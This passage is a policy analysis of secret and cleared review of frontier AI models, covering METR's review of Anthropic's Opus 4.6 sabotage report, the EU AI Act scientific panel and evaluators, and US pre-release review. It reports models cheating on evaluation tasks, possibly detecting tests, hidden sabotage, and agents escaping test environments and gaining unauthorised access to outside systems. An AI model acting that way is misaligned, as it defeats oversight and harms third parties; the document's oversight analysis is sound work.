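### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, shortly after releasing the model. METR began its official review the next day and published it on 12 March, so the review could not have affected the release.

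The report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the four intellectual property labels, but notes that one of those passages was only commercially sensitive, not intellectual property. METR considers the fifth label incomplete and would have written "public safety and operational security reasons".

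Most of this secrecy was therefore commercial. At most one passage in five concerned hazard information, and even that one partly protected Anthropic's own systems. The strongest argument for cleared review is that publication would itself endanger people, but this does little to explain why the public could not read this report in full. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it cut some text because it was commercially sensitive or proprietary "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

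METR largely agreed with that judgment. It found that disclosing any of the five passages would have a downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside. METR did not identify that passage, so readers don't know which information to ask for.

METR read the text behind all five redactions and reported that it had no large influence on METR's conclusions. For a reader who trusts METR to be honest and competent, this should mostly remove the reasonable suspicion that a redaction in a safety report hides a frightening test result.

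The attestation is weaker on two of the criteria. Whether a company's income should outweigh a reader's wish to know is a question of values. METR's technical skill gives it no special standing on that question, and those readers had no say. The materiality test is also oddly narrow, because it covers only redactions that bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Suppose a redacted passage persuades METR to agree with a claim, but another expert would have found it unconvincing. Read literally, the test would exclude that passage, even though METR's agreement depends on it. In practice, METR has gone further by also discussing which redactions influenced its conclusions, but a less careful reviewer could apply the test literally.

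### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was much less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

METR's main objection was to the tests for dangerous goals. Many of these put the model in an invented situation where it could misbehave, and METR expected that models could recognise such situations as artificial. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the testers learn little about how it behaves otherwise. METR also knew of some milder misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more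 than 10% of runs. METR thought there might be other undiscovered problems. It therefore rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But its system card, the public document describing the model and its test results, shows that five of the 16 first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that being singled out in this way might have pressured them.

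Anyone could have noticed the discrepancy in the survey, since both documents were public. Raising the objection about artificial tests required no clearance either. METR's access to the redacted passages let it rule out unpleasant surprises there, but its most serious criticisms came from its expertise, its own experiments and a close reading of what Anthropic had already published. Other researchers can check those criticisms and add to them.

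METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities appearing. That record is fair evidence about the model, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, so it cannot show that the decision was well founded at the time. Weeks of public use would also have exposed a model that often behaved dangerously, but might not have exposed one that had subtly poisoned its successor's training data.

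### Objections settled in private

METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the text it received on 11 February and one of a revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. The revision addressed two objections that METR had called significant and six it had called minor. METR recommends reading the review of the February text. Both reviews list the objections that METR removed, so readers can see what Anthropic had to fix.

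METR dropped or downgraded other objections because Anthropic gave it information that was not in the report. In the February review, METR labelled three objections "resolved by private correspondence" and downgraded a fourth from significant to minor. The public learned much more about some of Anthropic's answers than about others.

| METR's objection | What METR published about Anthropic's answer | Result |
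|---|---|---|
| Too little information on whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking | Anthropic shared more scan results and details of human review; the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and a basic human check found these no more worrying than the rest | Downgraded to minor |
| Anthropic had not analysed why the model had become more willing to help with safety research | Anthropic shared "some information about the cause" | Dropped |
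| Anthropic could have checked whether the model reasons openly about cheating | It generally does, in the test concerned | Dropped |
| Anthropic had not given the model's score on a test of rare, deliberate failures | The score was low | Dropped |

The first answer comes close to a gist. A critic could argue that 4% is too many, or ask what a "basic" check involved. The second is harder to challenge, because the public knows that METR asked for an explanation, received one and was satisfied, but can't judge whether the explanation was any good. Scientific referees also settle points with authors in private, but the paper they approve normally contains the evidence.

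It isn't clear that all of this needed to be private. Anthropic later added information about the test of rare failures to its March text, and METR then removed the objection. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the other information it had shared in correspondence. The four criteria applied only to the five marked passages.

Anthropic's private answers did not always help it. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at deception, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

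In another case, confidential evidence weakened one of Anthropic's public arguments. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR replied in February that the changes in scale and training were significant enough to prevent it from drawing strong assurance from the older model's behaviour, a judgment based partly on what Anthropic had told it privately. In its March review, METR wrote that the changes were "plausibly" significant enough. It explains only in general terms that it updated some objections after Anthropic's revisions. METR also reworded this objection during Anthropic's publication check to reveal less about the changes, and reported that none of its major conclusions depended on what it removed.

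Readers of this exchange learn that an informed outsider doubts the comparison, which they wouldn't have learned from Anthropic's report alone. But they can't tell how large the changes were, why METR softened its wording, or whether its original concern was justified. An attestation that goes against the company is as hard for them to check as one that supports it.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review, just as OpenAI could veto METR's reports on OpenAI's models. But in this case METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared.

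### Evidence that was never in the report

METR's next review shows how much the four criteria can miss. It covered one section of a broader Anthropic risk report from February 2026, on the risk that AI could automate research and development (R&D) and so speed up work on weapons or on AI itself. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way.

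METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a section that relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up, and the full employee survey. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the section, and METR states that it did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

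A redaction shows readers that something is missing and roughly where. If a company summarises its evidence in a sentence and never puts the details into the report, there is nothing to black out or to justify in a footnote. A report with no redactions can therefore leave out more information than one with five. There is no sign that Anthropic wrote the section this way to avoid scrutiny, and a summary is often the natural way to write. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny of its redactions could leave the sensitive material out of the first draft.

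METR made some of the hidden evidence public. Anthropic had shared the survey questions in correspondence, and METR quoted enough of them to show flaws in the survey. The lowest answer employees could give on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so the answers could not establish that the risk was very low. The survey also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

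METR also found a counting error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees it followed up with had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Unlike the changed answers, this error could not be detected from the public documents. METR called it a significant issue in its original review, then removed that point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

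METR's summary (2026), published in May, agrees that the risk was very low but considers the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of use, there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. The review supports cleared review more strongly than METR's agreement alone would, because METR separated the question of whether the model was dangerous from the question of whether Anthropic had shown that it wasn't, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review.

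### From experiment to company policy

Anthropic has since written the four criteria into the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons for a redaction, without ruling out others. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and aims to give a brief reason for each. Reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, except for confidential information, which includes a model's architecture, cost and size. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to respond to reviewers.

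A full outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, calls this a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees who help oversee the company) makes that judgment.

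Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review itself, and it must approve the reviewers. It had not requested one by the time Anthropic published its next risk report in August, which Mowshowitz notes with some regret in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The policy still treats secrecy mainly as a matter of redactions. It asks reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks, so they could object to evidence being left out. But Anthropic has to disclose and justify only the text it removes, so it could omit the survey questions and monitoring results that METR saw in the spring from a future report without saying so.

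## The European Union's scientific panel and external evaluators

METR read Anthropic's unredacted reports at Anthropic's invitation, but the European Union has given one group of cleared reviewers a basis in law. Article 68 of the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the EU, sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can demand documents from AI companies, test their models and fine them.

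The EU also relies on external evaluators to test companies' models. A code of practice sets out when a company needs them and what access they should have. The Commission picks the panel's members, but each company appoints its own evaluators, who work most closely with the models.

### How the Commission chose sixty experts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the European Commission to hold an open call and select panel members for their expertise, independence and impartiality. The Commission may appoint up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms. It ran the first call from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon was among those chosen, reports that more than 1,000 people applied. On 1 June 2026 the Commission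 announced a full panel of 60.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's warnings during the intervening year. The panel existed for only the last two months of that period.

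The regulation limits the choice of experts by nationality. It calls for at least one and at most three from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply. These countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel. The European Commission's list of 60 members includes 49 from these countries, one more than the minimum, and every EU country has at least one member. The 11 members from elsewhere include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one person from China.

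The limits stop a few large countries from dominating the panel, but they also restrict the Commission's choice in a field where the leading companies are mostly American and Chinese. People who know those companies well are more likely to compete for the 12 places open to outsiders. The panel loses some knowledge as a result, though it may also have fewer members with close ties to the companies.

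No AI company can veto a member or refuse to renew one, which is a clear advantage over METR's position. But members depend on the Commission, which decides whether they get a second term, appoints them to particular tasks, and pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member who works unprompted on a warning about a dangerous model is not paid for it. That may not deter a well-paid professor, but it gives members more incentive to answer the Commission's questions than to raise new ones.

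### Members' ties to AI companies

During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission (2025) applied the rule to applicants too, so nobody could apply while working for a developer. But someone could leave a developer one month and apply the next, because neither the regulation nor this rule in the call imposes a waiting period.

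Several members have worked for developers. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls worked at Google DeepMind. Others come from organisations that test models for developers. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Charlotte Stix has worked there, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Most members are academics, according to the Commission, and the rest work in public bodies, independent research or civil society.

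The ban covers a member's own contracts but does not clearly cover those of the member's employer. A person can work for Apollo Research or METR without having a contract with OpenAI, even though both organisations depend on OpenAI for access to its unreleased models. The regulation deals with such interests by requiring members to declare anything that could reasonably be thought to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and to update the declaration when something changes.

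The Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interest with their biographies. This helps outsiders because members have a legal duty to declare their interests, so a journalist can look for any that are missing. METR, by contrast, disclosed its staff's social ties voluntarily. Declaring an interest doesn't remove it, so the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research centre, has to decide whether a member should keep away from a particular task.

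The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, doubted from the start that this could work. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and capturing academia. It concludes that, in these conditions, the Commission cannot meet the Act's requirement to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. If so, the panel's large share of academics is less reassuring than it looks, because a professor with no contract may still depend on a company's research grants or computing power.

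Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, took a more relaxed view in Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner pointed out that the best people in the field often have ties to industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to attack models to find weaknesses, but thought this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

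Zenner is probably right about the shortage of experts. Few people have tested a frontier model before release, and most of them did so with a developer's permission. A panel without any of them would be more independent but would know less about how companies conduct tests and where they cut corners. Past employment at a developer can even help, since a former employee may know which internal document to ask for and may have left because of a disagreement over safety.

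But balance across the whole panel helps only when the whole panel does the work. For each task, the Commission normally appoints a rapporteur to lead and two contributors. If two of those three have ties to the company in question, the independence of the other 57 members does little to offset those ties. The regulation tells the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it makes these appointments, but does not require it to publish who is working on which task. Readers of the declarations therefore know each member's interests but may not know which tasks those interests could affect.

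Members from evaluation organisations have another interest, which doesn't favour developers. The panel advises on how to evaluate models, and the AI Office is deciding what qualifies an external evaluator. A member whose employer provides evaluations could benefit from rules that require more evaluations or favour the employer's methods. That member's advice may still be the best available, but it would carry more weight if someone without this interest agreed.

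The panel also draws heavily on a few networks. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, lists ten of the 60 members as affiliates. The University of Cambridge names five panel members who are current or former members of a single research centre, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Colleagues tend to share ideas about which risks matter and which tests are convincing, so they are more likely to overlook the same mistake. Belonging to the same network is not a conflict of interest, however, and ELLIS is large.

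### What the panel can see

Joining the panel does not give a member the right to read a company's files. To get them, the panel has to ask the Commission to request them from the company, through a procedure with several stages:

1. A rapporteur must make the request, and the rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
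2. At least a third of the members, 20 on a panel of 60, must authorise it.
3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. It has two weeks, but can ask for more detail, and the two weeks begin only when the request is complete.
4. If the Commission obtains the documents, the rapporteur must promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how to keep them safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

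Only the rapporteur and contributors may then read the documents, and only for a limited time. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but they also limit what the panel knows when it votes. A formal warning takes a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 places are filled, so at least 28 of the people voting for a warning based on these documents will not have read them. They have to trust three colleagues, much as the public has to trust METR. Sixty experts would be good at finding one another's errors if they could all examine the evidence, but here most of them can only question those who have.

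Panel members have a strict duty not to reveal confidential information they acquire through the panel. Article 68(4), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also bars them from taking instructions from anyone, which protects them from pressure by the Commission as well as the companies. Article 78 imposes confidentiality on everyone involved in applying the Act and specifically protects trade secrets and source code. It exempts disclosures that EU trade-secret law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest, but a member who relied on that exemption would take a considerable personal risk.

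The EU's founding treaties also require panel members to maintain professional secrecy after they leave. This duty is stricter than the confidentiality clause that OpenAI published for its assessors, which mostly expires after two years.

The companies have no right to approve what the panel publishes. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The last phrase is vague and could cover hazard information, but also an opinion that would embarrass the EU in a trade negotiation. The AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, helps to run the secretariat and so has a say in whether that advice is published.

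### What happens after a warning

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also issue one to argue that a model belongs in the Act's strictest category, for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

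An alert must identify the company, set out the facts and give reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, though it can delay the start of that period by asking for more information. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to tell the public or to give the panel reasons for closing the alert, although it must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents. In Pettit's terms, the panel has a forum that must consider its challenge but need not answer it satisfactorily.

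If the AI Office acts, it can demand documents under Article 91. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the testing. Under Article 93, the Office can require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or take it off the market. Companies that refuse to cooperate face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

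These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission began using them after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

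The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission's page on the panel lists the subjects as loss of control of models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. In warnings reported by Euronews and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts said that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

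The panel then supplied questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

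This is a useful form of cleared review because the experts know what to ask and the Commission can punish a company that gives a false answer. But the regulation gives the panel no automatic right to see the answers, so the panel may help write the questions without being able to judge the replies.

The Commission has not announced a qualified alert. According to its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their first projects. The account mentions no alert or published opinion. There could still have been an alert, since nothing requires the AI Office to announce one. The lack of published work is not much of a criticism after less than six months, but it means that nobody can yet assess whether the panel has a record of reliable judgments, which is one of Gutmann and Thompson's two grounds for trusting experts.

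Which models the law covers is also in dispute. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law plainly doesn't apply to testing, and that treating an escaped agent as a product in service would be a stretch. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and the Hugging Face attack did affect customers there.

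The official's position seems sensible as policy, since it would be odd for a company to lose its exemption by selling a model but keep it when the model breaks into someone else's computers. A court would have to decide whether it is good law. Even if the Commission wins, it would not police testing that stays contained, as the official accepted. METR's work in early 2026 was largely about models that companies were using internally. On the narrower reading, the panel might have no power to examine such models until something had gone wrong.

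The AI Office may also lack the staff to act on many warnings. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported Virkkunen as saying that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. Uuk summarises a letter in which several civil society groups complain to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups call for the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

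### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Companies have to evaluate their models with systemic risk even if the AI Office doesn't investigate. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, companies should test such a model themselves and also appoint independent external evaluators to test it. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercially sensitive information they need to see.

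A company may do without external evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. It may also do without them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the absence of evaluators in its report to the AI Office.

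Both exceptions have a legitimate purpose. Repeating every test after a trivial update would waste the time of the few evaluators there are, and in some fields there may be nobody available. But the company makes the first judgment in each case. An external evaluator would be well placed to challenge a claim of similarity, as METR did with Opus 4.6, but there may not be one if the AI Office accepts the claim.

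The AI Office is trying to define independence more precisely. In July 2026 it presented a draft system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the company's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised questions, including about how to score financial and managerial independence. METR would presumably score well on financial independence, since it takes no payment from developers. The right score is less clear for an evaluator whose access the company can end. Evidence from other industries also gives reason to worry about letting companies choose their auditors.

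The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Companies send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and companies can leave out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require them to publish the evaluators' own reports, and it leaves existing confidentiality agreements in place, so a company with an approval right like OpenAI's could still keep a finding from the public.

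The Code's terms are more generous for researchers who test a model after its release. Companies should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules on responsible testing and disclosure. A company may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, and can ask for longer only in exceptional cases where publication would materially increase the risk. This comes close to limiting secrecy to hazard information, and a company can't get a longer delay just because it dislikes a finding. But the company has already decided to release the model by the time these researchers test it.

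### Why depth of access matters

The Code says external evaluators should have adequate access, information and time. How "adequate" is defined matters because each kind of access lets a reviewer find different problems.

| What the reviewer can use | What it can find | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model as customers use it | Dangerous answers that an ordinary user could get | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
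| A version without safeguards, with its chain of thought | What a determined attacker might get from the model, and signs that it recognises tests | Whether training taught the model to keep some reasoning out of its chain of thought |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and training records | Patterns that the written reasoning leaves out, and training rewards that encouraged bad behaviour | How employees actually use and supervise the model |
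| Staff, internal systems and incident records | Skipped tests, unreported incidents, and rules that people ignore in practice | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

Suppose an evaluator asks the public version of a model for help with a pathogen a hundred times, and the model refuses each time. The evaluator has learned that the safeguard withstood those attempts, but not whether the model could help without it. That becomes the important question if someone later finds a way around the safeguard, or steals the model and removes it. The evaluator can answer it directly by testing a version without safeguards.

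Even that version doesn't show why a model behaves as it does. METR got Anthropic to correct its account of the pressure on its models' chain of thought by questioning the company, and it couldn't have done this by querying the models alone.

Time also matters because it limits how many runs an evaluator can do. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its task once in every thousand runs. An evaluator who has time for 500 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no sabotage (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 5,000 runs, the chance falls below 1%. If both evaluators reported finding nothing, a reader who didn't know the number of runs would give the two reports the same weight. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, which evaluators can cite when a company offers them only a few days.

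The Code's rules on access extend to activations, chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". Companies have good reason to be cautious, because each extra copy of a model with few safeguards is another that someone could steal. But the evaluator and the company may disagree about what is appropriate, and under the Code the company keeps control of the model during the dispute. An expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 is in a stronger position, because the Commission can fine a company that withholds access.

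The AI Office is now considering whether evaluators should work inside companies, as METR did at Anthropic, and will hold a workshop on such "embedded" evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a company could redact or delay a report, and whether reports should show how redactions affect their conclusions. METR and the companies have so far settled these questions by private contract. The call also suggests rotating individual evaluators and making them wait before they take certain jobs, which would guard against capture.

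If the AI Office wrote the answers into its guidance, an evaluator could refuse bad terms by citing a public standard. Evaluators now have to negotiate each concession with a company that could invite someone else. But the workshop is only a consultation, and deeper access won't help the public much unless publication rules also improve.

### What an outsider can do

The Act has a separate body for wider participation, the Advisory Forum. Its 174 members come from civil society, academia and industry, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the AI Office briefed members on enforcement and recent incidents and asked for their views on AI agents and AI companions. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that one of the two new co-chairs works for a civil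 liberties group and the other for a Portuguese AI company.

The Forum cannot issue qualified alerts, and the Act doesn't give it the panel's power to seek a company's documents. The obvious reason is that AI companies can sit on the Forum and would be reading their competitors' files. As a result, the group with the widest range of interests can't see the confidential evidence, so it can debate what the rules should be but not check whether a particular model is safe.

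Members of the public have a few ways to raise objections. Because the panel's membership is public, a researcher who finds a problem can write to its members, who can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission. If three members ask, the chair may arrange a hearing with outside groups, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The system's rules are also public, so critics can object to the one-third threshold or to the secrecy of closed alerts without seeing trade secrets. The United States government, by contrast, has refused to release its framework for testing models.

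An EU citizen or resident who wants to see the evidence itself can ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The regulation covers documents that companies have sent to the Commission as well as those it wrote. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the document. If only part of a document is sensitive, the requester should get the rest.

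This follows the distinction between hazard information and trade secrets quite well. A requester cannot demand a virus protocol by arguing that the public deserves to know, but can make that argument about the length of a test or the wording of a staff survey. The argument is still hard to win, because EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of investigation files should stay confidential, and requesters have to rebut that presumption for documents they haven't read. No court has settled how far this presumption applies to AI safety files.

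Someone whose request fails can ask the Commission to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions, free of charge. It can inspect the disputed documents, which makes it another kind of cleared reviewer, and a member of the public can start its review by complaining. Its recommendations are not binding. A court can annul the refusal, but a case may take years, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then.

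Challenging the safety judgment is harder than challenging the secrecy. Firms that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. Other people can complain to their national authorities, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. To challenge the AI Office's decision to close an alert, a citizen would have to persuade the EU courts that the decision affects them directly and individually. The courts interpret that test narrowly, and a risk shared by 450 million people is hard to present as an individual concern.

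An AI company has no such difficulty when the Commission orders it to change or withdraw a model, because the order is addressed to it. The company can then challenge the impartiality of the experts behind the order. ICCL warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceuticals case in which this had happened. This gives the Commission a strong reason to avoid experts whom companies could accuse of hostility. Choosing an expert who is too lenient carries less legal risk, because a lenient expert tends to produce no order, and the people left at risk will rarely have anything to challenge in court.

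## Secret government review of AI models in the United States

In the summer of 2026, the US federal government set up a pre-release review of the most capable AI models. The reviewers follow a framework that the government has shown to AI companies but not to the public. The European Union also keeps much of its evidence about AI models confidential, but anyone can read the rules its reviewers follow.

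Under this arrangement, two groups get early access to a model. Government testers examine what it can do, while "trusted partners" are organisations that use it, for example, to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Only the government testers act as cleared reviewers, because a partner such as a bank that checks its systems with an unreleased model doesn't have to give an opinion on whether the model is safe.

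### The order of 2 June

The government's plans followed an announcement in April that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains that banks, hospitals and utilities could use such a model to find and repair weaknesses, but criminals could use it to find the same weaknesses and shut those services down.

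On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review with four parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a way of measuring how good a model is at hacking and similar tasks, and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
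2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

Companies take part voluntarily. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

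The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology could apparently escape the review, though many people would consider it just as dangerous. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners rather than public release, and that the order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model to themselves. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days.

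Officials who handle a model have to follow rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, much as METR does. But a company can't stop working with the government as easily as it can with METR, because the government has other powers over the company.

### CAISI stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, was already evaluating frontier models and publishing its findings. Within days of the order, administration officials told it to stop publishing, according to press reports. Gizmodo, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Some others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

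The reports also worried Ted Budd, a Republican senator from the president's own party. Budd (2026) wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A press release from his office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presented publication as a way to keep America's lead in AI.

CAISI's staff can find serious faults without publishing anything. But published evaluations let outsiders see how government testers reason, and over several years they build the kind of record that Gutmann and Thompson consider a reason to trust experts. Government testers can publish at least some of their work, as Britain's AI Security Institute still does.

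### Two decisions in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

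The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The nonprofit also says the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

In a letter to the administration, five U.S. senators (2026) wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern. The concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Amazon had raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

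Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June the department let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which returned the next day. The department did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

Outsiders also had to guess why the department had reversed its decision. Anthropic might have fixed the jailbreak, officials might have decided it was less dangerous than they feared, or the company might have made some unrelated concession. A user deciding whether to rely on the restored models would want to know which of these had happened.

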